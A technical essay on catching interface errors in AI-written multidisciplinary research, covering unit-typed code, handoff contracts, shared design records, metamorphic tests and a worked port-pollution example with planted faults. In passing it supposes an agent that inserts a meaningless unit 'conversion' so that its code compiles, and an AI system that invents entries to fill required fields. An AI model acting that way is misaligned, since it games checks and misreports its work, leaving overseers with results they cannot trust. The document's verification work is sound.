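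The same data show how little a second and third model add. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the referees' criticisms. Three independent reviewers of that quality should raise

1 − 0.731³ ≈ 61%,

but the three models together raised 46.3%. Some criticisms may simply be hard for any reviewer, so shared blind spots needn't explain the whole shortfall. The three models also came from three different companies, and two copies of one model would presumably overlap more. Replacing a single referee with a single model did much less harm, since a model and a referee made the same point in 5.1% of pairs.

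Habits that language models share can also distort tests of AI reviewers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used language models to plant errors in papers, and warns that these models may favour mistakes that other language models notice easily. The detection rates would then overstate how well AI reviewers find the errors that matter to experts. A manual check found that 82.5% of the planted errors were valid, but valid errors can still be unusually easy to notice.

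In the five-part study, reviewers who caught half of the handoff faults left a risk of 12%. Suppose that the reviewer is now the model that wrote the study, and that it repeats its own wrong assumption in 80% of the cases where a handoff is faulty. It catches only a fifth of those faults, and even if it still finds 90% of the faults in the parts, the remaining risk is

1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.96⁴ ≈ 17%,

which is almost as high as with specialists who never look at the handoffs. The 80% is invented too, but an editor could measure it by giving the same faulty handoffs to the model that wrote them and to a different one.

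## Interface specifications and automatic checks at the handoff

A reviewer who checks a handoff has to work out what the sender meant by a value and what the receiver needed. Engineers try to settle this in advance with an interface specification, a written statement of what crosses an interface. Once the sender's meaning and the receiver's needs are written down, a program can do part of the comparison.

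### Who decides what crosses an interface

*Interface management* (2015), a European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) standard for European space projects, makes each supplier responsible for its own side of an interface. The customer, or someone the customer appoints, is responsible for the interface as a whole. In the three spacecraft failures described earlier, nobody had the specific job of knowing what one team needed from another.

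The customer first lists the interfaces and writes the requirements for each. The suppliers describe their own sides, and they all work towards a shared design, which goes into an interface control document. While the design is still changing, only the person responsible for the interface has to sign this document. Once the design is final, everyone involved signs and the document is "frozen" so that manufacturing can begin. To change a frozen document, a supplier has to submit a formal proposal, which everyone has to approve. Such a change usually has a major effect on costs or the schedule. NASA also expects projects to record the assumptions behind each decision to approve or refuse a change.

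Engineers rarely know every detail at the start. PPI's *Training manual for Elements of Interface Definition and control*, which reproduces NASA guidance, says they should still identify every parameter that matters, mark each unknown as a "void", put bounds on it, and schedule dates for narrowing the bounds.

Interface documents can fall behind the design. NASA's *Interface Control and Verification* (1997) attributes problems in assembling and testing the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft to outdated or incomplete interface documents. It recommends a dedicated engineer for these documents and warns against keeping separate copies at the project and its supplier.

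### A record for one value

An AI-written study hardly needs signed documents, but it could attach a short record to every value that passes from one field to another. This is a record for the factory's emissions of 10 tonnes, next to what the cost calculation needs (the details are invented):

| Field | What the emissions estimate provides | What the cost calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Factory emissions | Factory emissions |
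| Definition | Mass of carbon that leaves the chimney as carbon dioxide, without purchased electricity | Mass of carbon dioxide that leaves the chimney, without purchased electricity |
| Unit | Tonnes of 1,000 kg | Tonnes of 1,000 kg |
| Convention | Carbon entering the air is positive | Carbon entering the air is positive |
| Reference date | 2025 | 2025 |
| Valid range | Factory at full load all year | Factory at its actual load, about half |
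| Uncertainty | Plus or minus 4 tonnes (95% range), mostly from the fuel meter | A 95% range |
| Source | Fuel log, version 3 | Any source that a reader can open |

The middle column is the promise and the right column is the requirement. They differ in definition and valid range. The definition is easy to fix by multiplying by 44/12. But a factory at half load doesn't necessarily emit half as much, so someone has to go back to the climate scientist about the valid range. For a health risk, the record would name a reference group, such as factory workers or residents, instead of a date.

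People are probably most likely to skip the right column, but even a perfect record of the emissions doesn't help an economist who has never written down what the formula requires.

Authors should also be able to enter "unknown" in any field. Suppose nobody can tell whether the 10 tonnes are carbon or carbon dioxide. This void is easy to bound, because the cost is either 1,000 or about 3,670 dollars. If the factory's owners would make the same decision at either cost, the study can continue. If not, somebody has to find out which it is. An AI system that must fill in every field may invent an entry, and a false label, such as the earlier claim about Turner's coefficients, is worse than a blank.

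If two records name the same fuel meter as a source of uncertainty, a program can also warn that their errors may move together.

### Languages that track units

The strictest automatic check comes from programming languages that keep track of units. Haynes (2026), in *Decidable By Construction*, describes a language called Clef, whose compiler (the program that translates the code before it runs) infers the unit of every result. Haynes credits the underlying method to earlier work by Kennedy. The compiler treats a unit as a list of exponents, here for kilograms, metres and seconds:

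force: (1, 1, −2)

mass × acceleration: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) = (1, 1, −2)

mass × velocity: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, −1)

Multiplying two quantities adds the exponents of their dimensions, while subtracting one from another requires those exponents to match. The compiler therefore accepts "force minus mass times acceleration" and rejects "force minus mass times velocity" before the program can run.

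So far this is dimensional analysis by machine. But a programmer can also declare carbon and carbon dioxide as separate units, which turns a difference in definition into a difference in units. In F#, an older language with the same kind of check, it looks like this:

```
[<Measure>] type tC      // tonnes of carbon
[<Measure>] type tCO2    // tonnes of carbon dioxide
[<Measure>] type USD

let factory = 10.0<tC>
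let trucks  = 5.0<tCO2>
let price   = 100.0<USD/tCO2>

let total = factory + trucks               // rejected
let cost : float<USD> = factory * price    // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the sum because the units differ. It rejects the cost because the product is in dollars times tonnes of carbon per tonne of carbon dioxide, when the programmer asked for dollars. The calculation passes once it includes the conversion:

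```
let perCarbon = 44.0<tCO2> / 12.0<tC>
let cost : float<USD> = factory * perCarbon * price    // accepted
```

But the compiler can't check whether a label is correct. If someone writes 10.0<tCO2> for a figure in tonnes of carbon, the code still compiles. An agent trying to get its code to run could also insert a "conversion" of 1.0<tCO2/tC>, which compiles and again gives the wrong cost of 1,000 dollars.

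The check also usually covers only one program. Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data passed between programs in a file, and no compiler checks the sentences in a draft paper. Haynes wants the Clef language to preserve a value's meaning when it moves between programs and machines, because a result that is correct in one place can change meaning in another. Clef is a company's own language, and the case for its design rests on proofs and worked examples, not on a count of errors caught in use.

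### Fixed rules at the handoff

Other checks inspect the values themselves. Maat, the software from Elina's company, compares each handoff between agents with a stored contract, which might contain price limits, tax rules or a patient's identity. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so the same handoff always gets the same result.

Elina tested Maat in 522 trials of six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. She put wrong data into the workflows and compared runs without Maat to runs where Maat could stop the work. In one insurance case, Maat stopped a payout of 1,310 euros where the contract allowed 810. In a retail case, it detected that three marketplaces listed the same product at 27.99, 21.99 and 19.99 euros.

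The first version of her article reported better scores in all six workflows. She withdrew that claim in September 2026, after an audit showed that some of her scoring programs had counted every early stop as a success. She then read all 94 stops. Maat had stopped 45 runs because of the errors she had planted and 13 because of other genuine errors, and one stop was a reasonable request for a human decision. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

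| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Change in score, selected runs | Change in score if unexplained stops count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, from enquiry to invoice | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Analysis of business processes | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
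| Health insurance claims | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The selected runs include only those that finished or that Maat stopped because of a verified error, so this column leaves out most of Maat's own mistakes. For hospital triage, it covers only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. A justified stop also gets a full score even though it produces no invoice or diagnosis, so the scores measure harm avoided more than work completed. The last column is a deliberately harsh lower bound, and a fair estimate probably lies between the two columns.

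Some of the false alarms were interface errors. In eight cases, an agent correctly left a field empty, for instance because a patient had no allergies, and Maat treated the answer as missing. In another, Maat read the number of transactions in each country as a tax rate. Most of the others (22) came from a fault that carried over information from earlier trials. Elina has since corrected these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported new live runs.

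Elina states that Maat can reject only violations that somebody has encoded as a rule, so a fluent but false statement passes if no rule covers it. Even breaking an existing rule may not stop the work. When one retail agent repeatedly counted revenue twice, Maat only recorded a warning and let the work continue. Elina has since changed this so that double counting stops the work.

When an automatic check reports no error, the handoff may be correct, but the rule may also be reading the wrong field, or the run may have stopped before reaching the check. In the sales workflow, one customer's contract served as the standard for five customers, so many of the checks made sense for only that customer.

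In research, rules of this kind seem best suited to things that must stay the same throughout a study. A program could easily check that every part uses the same population forecast, or compare the two columns of a value record, but it could not determine whether the forecast was a sensible choice.

### A shared design record

Fixed rules are hard to maintain while the work is still changing. Two recent engineering projects give language models a larger role in handling this problem, in quite different ways.

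In *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol designed a small rocket engine with a thrust of 500 newtons. The agent coordinated separate programs for performance, cooling, fuel injection, combustion and strength. All of them drew on a shared design record of current values with their units, sources and dependencies. A new result entered the record only after passing its checks, and engineers had to approve major changes.

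The dependencies matter when somebody revises a value. None of 74 cooling designs met all the limits at the mixture of oxygen and fuel that gave the best performance. The engineers had authorised a richer mixture if this happened, and with it the agent found eight acceptable designs among 70. The new mixture also changed the flows through the injectors, so a calculation based on the old flows would not have applied to the revised engine.

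He and colleagues tested this protection by changing the mixture ratio from 1.09 to 1.095. The system marked 24 files and results in 11 stages as outdated, but it marked none with the revision checks off. It also blocked an outdated geometry file from reaching the program that calculates strength, whereas the version without the checks accepted the file.

These tests show little more than that the mechanism works as its designers intended. They were six replays without a language model, and the researchers had registered the expected results in advance from the dependencies they knew about. The tests would not have revealed a dependency missing from the record. The engine is a single simulated design that nobody has built.

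A tidy record can also make a wrong connection look sound. At one stage, the agent paired a temperature profile with the wrong cooling design, and the strength calculation still returned a pass. The agent noticed the mistake only when it inspected the files afterwards.

The project also contains good examples of why a unit isn't enough. The program that predicts the injector's spray takes the flow of the real propellants as input but gives results for water. By the researchers' formula, the water flow that corresponds to a given fuel flow is

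√(1,000 / 791.3) ≈ 1.12

times as high, where the numbers are the densities of water and fuel. An agent that noticed the word "water" and converted the input first would enter a fuel flow 12% too high, still in kilograms per second. Similarly, the study gives one spray angle of about 80° across the whole cone and another of 30° from the axis to the edge. A record with only "degrees" would invite somebody to compare them directly.

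Whether a design passes a check can also depend on how the measured quantity is defined. The selected injector's predicted and simulated spray angles had to be within 5% of each other, and the difference was 3.5%. That figure uses the average of ten moments in the simulation, three of which were flagged because the angle was ambiguous. Without those three, the difference is 5.1% and the injector would fail. He and colleagues report both figures and keep the first, but a later user who saw only "passed" would not know how close the injector came to failing.

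### An agent that adapts to the input

Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, start from the opposite problem, that fixed interfaces break whenever a supplier changes something. They let a language model read the instructions, inspect the data and write the connecting code, while verified programs do the engineering calculations.

Their test came from GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine parts that employs Pradas-Gómez. An engine manufacturer had sent new data about the forces on a part, with four changes:

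| Change | Effect on a fixed program |
|---|---|
| A different file format (YAML instead of JSON) | Needs new code to read the file |
| Imperial instead of metric units | Silent error |
| Points named "right" and "left" instead of "port" and "starboard" | Later analysis fails |
| An instruction to multiply the forces in one direction by 1.04 | Silent error |

Forgetting the factor of 1.04 is the more dangerous of the two silent errors because it makes the forces only about 4% too small, which is easy to miss. If a program reads forces in pounds as newtons, they are too small by a factor of 4.45, and an experienced engineer would probably notice.

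The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four changes in ten out of ten runs. Two engineers who supervised it in different ways also got the same correct result. This is encouraging, but ten runs of one task can't establish high reliability. With a success rate of p, ten successes in a row have a probability of p¹⁰, which falls to 5% at

p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

The results show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time on this task. Showing a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row. The same model also judged the scripts, though a company expert reviewed every judgment and agreed. All the necessary information was in the files or the instructions, so the agent never had to notice that anything was missing.

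An agent's flexibility carries a risk that did not appear in the ten runs. A fixed program that doesn't recognise "right" and "left" stops, and somebody investigates. An agent can translate the names and continue, but left and right depend on whether the viewer stands in front of the engine or behind it. If the agent swapped them, the analysis would run with the forces on the wrong sides, and there might be no error to alert anyone.

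The engineer is supposed to catch this, but Pradas-Gómez and colleagues worry that supervising agents could become exhausting and that engineers could lose skills they no longer practise. Their agent does leave its code for the engineer to inspect. It would also help if the agent had to enter each translation, such as "right = starboard, viewed from behind", in a shared record where a fixed program or the supplier could check it. The two approaches are compatible, but neither project tested them together.

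### Specifications that people ignore or leave incomplete

Mars Climate Orbiter had a correct specification that nobody compared with the data, and Ariane 5's specification left out the new trajectory. A study with a record for every value could likewise fail if nobody compares the values with their records, or if the records leave out a new condition.

Automatic checks work well against the first problem if they can stop the work. An author can overlook a written unit, but code with incompatible units won't compile. Maat can compare every handoff with the contract, even when the people involved are tired or hurried, and RocketAgent can refuse an outdated file. False alarms weaken this protection because users tend to switch off a check that is usually wrong. A hospital would have good reason to switch off a check that raised 17 false alarms in 22 stops.

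Omissions are harder to catch. The value record shows when a field such as "valid range" has been left empty, but it has no field for an assumption that nobody thought of. Unit checks don't catch such an assumption either, and contract checks can catch it only after somebody has recognised the danger and written a rule, perhaps because the assumption has already caused an error.

A record of dependencies can do slightly better. If the Ariane engineers had recorded that their reasons for leaving some variables unprotected depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, changing the rocket would have marked those reasons as outdated, even if nobody had foreseen an overflow. Somebody would still have had to record the dependency, but that is easier than describing exactly how it could fail.

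Having an agent follow the written procedure can also expose omissions. While developing their test, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues found that the company's instructions left out steps that experienced engineers took without thinking, and these had to be added. A new employee might have found the same gaps, but an agent can try the instructions many times before anyone relies on them.

Mirji and colleagues propose looking for unstated assumptions directly. Their assistant, aïra, takes a recording or transcript of a meeting between researchers from different fields. One agent, based on GPT-4o, identifies the disciplines. Other agents then describe each field's perspective, collect decisions and the assumptions behind them, and build a glossary of terms likely to cause confusion. The assistant also suggests disciplines missing from the discussion.

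It is not known whether this works. Mirji and colleagues gave aïra to 17 participants in a summer programme for philosophers and neuroscientists, but only to test whether the process was feasible. Some participants found it helpful for clarifying unfamiliar terms, but nobody measured whether it found assumptions that the researchers had missed. The agent responsible for assumptions searches the transcript for expressions of uncertainty and "if … then" conditions, and it is instructed not to invent content. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the agent more likely to find assumptions that somebody has at least partly stated.

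aïra also needs a meeting. When one AI system writes the whole study, aïra could perhaps read the messages between that system's agents instead, but agents that share an assumption are unlikely to state it.

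## Testing the whole chain, with a worked example

An end-to-end test runs the whole chain from first input to final output. It sometimes exposes an assumption that nobody thought of, which a record or a rule can't cover. The engineers of the Starliner capsule split their tests at the point where one company's job ended, and they missed a fault just beyond it.

AI-written research is in one respect easier to test than a spacecraft, because a reviewer who has working code can rerun the whole chain with different inputs, often within minutes. If the system provides only a finished paper, the reviewer has to rebuild the chain first, perhaps in a spreadsheet. For the five tests described here, a reviewer needs to know a few facts from each field but doesn't need to be able to judge its methods.

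### Known cases

A known-case test feeds in a case whose correct answer is already established. For a beam that is fixed at one end and carries a force F at the other, engineers have long known how far the free end moves:

δ = F L³ ÷ (3 E I)

L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of the material, and I is a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending. A program that simulates whole buildings should reproduce this result for a single beam.

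The choice of test case matters. A beam has one value of I for bending up and down and another for bending sideways, and a program can easily swap them. If the values are 0.04 and 0.06 respectively, the swap makes the calculated vertical movement a third too small. A test on a square beam would miss this error because the two values are equal. General checks of the physics don't help much either, because the program's results are correct for the same beam lying on its side.

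This swapped program is one of the deliberately wrong programs in *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether language models can write tests that expose wrong code. The study gave ten models 33 tasks from computational mechanics, which simulates how structures respond to forces. A test earned credit only if it accepted the correct program and rejected every wrong program prepared for that test.

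| Model | Tests that earned credit (average over tasks) | Programs that the model wrote correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 22 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.9% | 28 of 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 29 of 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.2% | 6 of 33 |

Three of the tasks concern buckling, in which a structure suddenly gives way under compression. No model earned credit for its tests on these tasks, although nine of the ten wrote a correct program for the easiest version, where the prompt supplied all the component functions. The scores for individual tasks don't show whether the tests accepted wrong programs or rejected correct ones.

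The prompts also described what each test should check, so the models didn't have to work that out themselves. But these were 2025 models that had one attempt at each set of tests and couldn't run them. A current agent that can run its tests would probably do better.

### Extreme cases

The right answer is often obvious when an input is extreme. For example, a factory that emits nothing causes no damage from emissions. A related test changes one input and checks whether the answer moves in the right direction. *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) describes software that schedules the pumps of an oil pipeline. The developers couldn't know the best schedule in advance, so in one test they raised the afternoon price of electricity and checked that the software planned less pumping then. A reviewer could run that test without knowing any hydraulics.

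Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, derived a set of such tests from mathematics. They studied programs that language models write to solve problems such as finding the cheapest delivery plan with a limited number of trucks. The tests check, for example, that allowing more trucks never makes the best plan worse and that the plan costs nothing if nobody needs a delivery. None of 326 correct programs failed these tests. A simpler test, which required the answer to change visibly when a limit became extremely tight, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same programs. A correct answer may not change if another limit is stricter.

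Li and Hai then planted 6,947 errors of eleven types, including these:

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The program maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% |
| A limit works in the wrong direction | 73.3% |
| A constraint is missing | 42.9% |
| One number is ten times too large | 38.8% |
| The quantity to be optimised, such as total cost, is doubled | 0% |

The tests detected 42.9% of missing constraints when they could use a separate, complete statement of the problem, but none when they could use only the AI's own program.

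The tests rarely caught numbers that were ten times too large, because a program that reads 10 as 100 behaves exactly like a correct program for a different problem. Its answers rise, fall and reach zero when they should. Nearly all the detections came from a test that swaps two similar items. Suppose suppliers A and B each deliver 10 units, at 3 and 5 dollars per unit. The total is 80 dollars, and swapping the prices must not change it. If the program multiplies A's price by ten, the total is 350 dollars before the swap and 530 after it.

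Li and Hai call the doubled objective harmless because the best plan stays the same. It is harmless to someone who wants only the plan. But if an economist uses the total cost as an input, the result will be wrong by a factor of two, and none of these tests would reveal the error.

### A change of units

If a reviewer enters the same quantity in a different unit, the final answer must stay the same. The developers of MOM6, a widely shared ocean model, use a very strict version of this test. They multiply every quantity inside the program by a power of 2 that depends on its unit, run the model, and convert the output back.

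In an example from MOM6's *Dimensional Consistency Testing*, horizontal lengths grow by a factor of 2⁶ = 64 and times by 2⁴ = 16, so speeds have to grow by 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Suppose that a faulty line of code adds a speed of 2 to a length of 3 and treats the sum as a length:

normal run: 3 + 2 = 5

rescaled run: (3 × 64 + 2 × 4) ÷ 64 = 3.125

The results differ, so the line must be wrong. Computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying by a power of 2 changes only the exponent and causes no rounding. The two runs of a correct program therefore agree to the last digit, so nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

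MOM6 scales horizontal distances and heights separately, though both are in metres. A program that declares carbon and carbon dioxide as separate units, as in the F# example, could scale them separately too.

In MOM6's *Testing*, the developers call such tests "quite useful for finding bugs", which is their opinion rather than a count of bugs found. Hallberg, Adcroft and Ward (2020) report in *Self-consistency Testing in the MOM6 Ocean Model in Support of Open Development* that the test left out external packages, so it stopped where the ocean model met code from elsewhere, which is the interface that matters most here.

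### A second route to the same result

A reviewer can also calculate the result from different data or by a different method. Mars Climate Orbiter transmitted the data needed for such a comparison throughout its flight. But agreement means little if both calculations contain the same mistake, and AI systems seem more likely to repeat a mistake they have just read.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty pieces of Java code from open-source projects. They ran every test on both the faulty code and the corrected version. A test could expose the fault, or it could confirm the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the corrected code. Most tests did neither, because the two versions behave alike on most inputs.

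| What the model saw | Tests that exposed the fault | Tests that confirmed the fault | Pieces of code with at least one exposing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 2.98% | 3.84% | 45 |
| The faulty code and a description of its purpose | 3.17% | 3.80% | 52 |
| Only the description | 4.50% | 2.69% | 73 |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% | 55 |

When the models were given the corrected code instead, 8.51% of their tests exposed the fault, but a real reviewer wouldn't have that version. A language model that had been given the faulty code wrote the descriptions, so some of them probably repeated the fault.

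Models that saw neither the code nor a description of it exposed faults in more pieces of code than models that saw the faulty code. They still had the code's name and surroundings, which were apparently enough to guess what it should do. Models that reason before answering were more easily misled, with 4.61% of their tests confirming the fault, compared with 2.94% for the others.

These are ordinary programming errors, and all the models have successors. Still, it seems wise to have tests and second calculations written by a person or model that knows the question and definitions but hasn't read the report's own calculation.

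### Planted errors

The other four tests examine the report, while planted errors examine the review. An editor puts known errors into a copy of the report and counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose that they find 8 of 10 planted errors and also 4 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of them, so the report had about

4 ÷ 0.8 = 5

real errors, and one remains. This is probably optimistic for interface errors, which may be harder to find than the ones an editor thinks of.

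Planted errors also make it possible to compare different reviewers. Li and Hai gave 132 faulty and 60 correct programs to their own tests and to several language models:

| Reviewer | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small model | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

Li and Hai then left out 24 planted changes that were harmless or that their tests could not possibly detect. Together, the tests and DeepSeek caught 106 of the remaining 108 faulty programs. DeepSeek caught 105 of these, so the tests added only one. The tests' main benefit was certainty, because a program that fails one definitely contradicts the stated meaning of its numbers, whereas somebody has to check DeepSeek's objections.

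That certainty depends on the stated meanings being right. In a more realistic trial, a language model first labelled each number in the problem as a limit, a price and so on. The tests then flagged 155 programs that had given the right answer. About 77% of these flags came from wrong labels rather than faulty programs.

### A report on deaths from a port

Suppose a city asks an AI system how many people die each year from the fine particles its port emits, and what these deaths cost. The system writes a four-part report. All the figures in this example are invented.

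| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (engineering) | 110.2 short tons × 0.907 | 100 tonnes a year |
| Pollution (atmospheric science) | 100 tonnes × 0.01 µg/m³ per tonne | 1.0 µg/m³, averaged over the population |
| Deaths (epidemiology) | 8,000 × (1 − 1.08^(−1.0/10)) | 61 a year |
| Cost (economics) | 61.3 × 10 million dollars | 613 million dollars a year |

The epidemiologists' relative risk is 1.08 per 10 µg/m³ (micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air), which means that the death rate rises by 8% when pollution rises by 10 µg/m³. The relationship is log-linear, so each further 10 µg/m³ multiplies the risk by 1.08 again, and a concentration C multiplies it by 1.08^(C/10).

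About 8,000 people die in the city each year from all causes, including the port's pollution. The share of deaths due to the pollution is therefore 1 − 1/1.08^(C/10). (If the 8,000 excluded those deaths, the correct formula would give 62 instead of 61, so even the word "baseline" needs a definition.)

Now plant three faults, one at a time. In each case, both parts are correct but don't fit together:

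| Fault | Deaths a year | Cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 613 |
| The pollution model reads short tons as tonnes | 68 | 676 |
| The death calculation reads 1.08 as the risk per 1 µg/m³ | 593 | 5,926 |
| The death calculation uses the highest concentration, 4.0 µg/m³ beside the port, as the average | 243 | 2,425 |
| All three | about 2,300 | about 23,000 |

With all three faults, the port appears to cause 29% of all deaths in the city, which should make anyone suspicious. If a reviewer then finds and corrects the misread risk, the estimate falls from 2,300 deaths to 267. The reviewer could easily think the review had succeeded and stop there, even though the estimate is still more than four times too high.

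### Which test catches which fault

| Test | Short tons read as tonnes | Risk read as per 1 µg/m³ | Peak used as average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µg/m³ must return a relative risk of 1.08 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Two districts with known pollution must return the right average | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| No emissions must mean no deaths | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 50 µg/m³ must cause a believable share of deaths | Missed | Caught | Missed |
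| The same emissions in tonnes and in short tons must give the same answer | Caught if the file states the unit | Missed | Missed |
| A rough calculation by hand must roughly agree | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Air monitors in residential areas must roughly agree | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The misread risk is the easiest error to find. According to the epidemiologists, an input of 10 µg/m³ has to return 1.08, but the faulty calculation returns 1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16. An extreme input also exposes the error. At 50 µg/m³, a level that some very polluted cities exceed, the correct formula attributes 32% of deaths to particles and the faulty one 98%. A rough calculation by hand is almost as quick. If 10 µg/m³ raises deaths by 8%, then 1 µg/m³ should raise them by about 0.8%, and 0.8% of 8,000 is 64.

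The result of 593 deaths doesn't look absurd on its own, because the correct chain would give exactly that number for a port with ten times the pollution. To catch the error, a reviewer has to compare the result with the 1.0 µg/m³ input.

Reading short tons as tonnes is the smallest fault and the hardest to notice. It passes every plausibility check because the faulty chain behaves like a correct chain for a port with 10% more emissions. The hand calculation gave 64 deaths, about as close to the faulty result of 68 as to the correct 61. If the relative risk could lie anywhere from 1.06 to 1.10, the correct chain gives between 46 and 76 deaths, a range that includes 68. The error still adds about 62 million dollars a year to the estimated cost.

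Changing the units reveals this fault only if the file records the original unit. If the file contains "110.2 short tons", the reviewer can enter the equivalent 100 tonnes and see the answer fall from 68 to 61. If it contains only "110.2", the reviewer may also assume tonnes, enter 110,200 kg, and get 68 both times. The test then passes despite the fault, and further testing cannot make up for the missing unit.

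To catch the peak concentration, a reviewer could invent a city in which 100,000 people breathe 4.0 µg/m³ from the port and 900,000 breathe 0.67. The average over the population is

0.1 × 4.0 + 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 1.0 µg/m³,

and the faulty chain uses 4.0. A simpler invented city, with the same pollution everywhere, would hide the fault in the same way that a square beam hides swapped values, because the peak and the average would be equal.

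However, whoever designs the two-district test must already know that the death calculation needs an average over people. If the two districts have the same area, averaging over area gives 2.3 µg/m³ and 142 deaths, and that figure could equally be called the "average". Air monitors can't show which average is needed either, since monitors at the port's fence would confirm the 4.0. The record for this value therefore has to state the definition, for example "annual average, weighted by population".

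### What the tests cost

Most of the tests take minutes for a chain as short as this one. Entering 10 µg/m³ takes less than a minute and exposes an error of 5.3 billion dollars, so leaving it out is hard to justify. Li and Hai ran each program about 25 times for their full set of tests, which took 0.014 seconds in total.

Nobody will run a full climate model dozens of times for a reviewer. Hallberg and colleagues describe an approach that needs less computing for the ocean model MOM6, whose developers routinely test it on about 40 standard cases. One laboratory simulates a single day of its global ocean to check that the model still reproduces an accepted result. A short run should expose a wrong unit as well as a long run would, but it can miss a fault that builds up slowly.

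The main requirement is usually people's time. Someone has to obtain monitor readings and separate the port's particles from those of traffic and heating. A second route of this kind is probably worthwhile only for results that important decisions depend on, or for interfaces where a misunderstanding would change the answer a lot. In the port report, that means checking the risk and the concentration before the tonnage.

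### When nobody knows the answer

New research addresses questions without known answers, so it may be impossible to test the whole chain on a known case. Individual parts can often still be tested this way. For example, the epidemiologists knew what their formula should return for 10 µg/m³, even though nobody knew how many people the port kills.

Otherwise, a reviewer can check how answers relate to each other, as in the test with the afternoon electricity price. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Its main weakness is that a person has to think of the relations and may miss important ones, as *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, points out.

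A relation can also be wrong. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes that each one come with a physical reason, the conditions under which it holds, and a justified tolerance. The relations in the port report need all three. Ten times the emissions should cause about ten times the deaths, but because the formula is log-linear, the correct chain gives 593 deaths rather than the exactly proportional 613. A reviewer who insisted on exact proportion would reject a correct report. Even the step from emissions to pollution is proportional only for particles the port emits directly. Some of its exhaust gases may turn into particles later, in amounts that depend on what else is in the air.

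Hallberg and colleagues tell ocean modellers that they can prove a model wrong but not right. The port report can't be proved right either, even with all three planted faults removed. If the study behind the 1.08 covered only people over 30, and 400 of the city's 8,000 deaths were of younger people, the calculation should have started from 7,600 deaths, which gives 58 instead of 61. The report would still pass every test in the table, and a reviewer would find the mismatch only by asking the epidemiologists whom they had studied.
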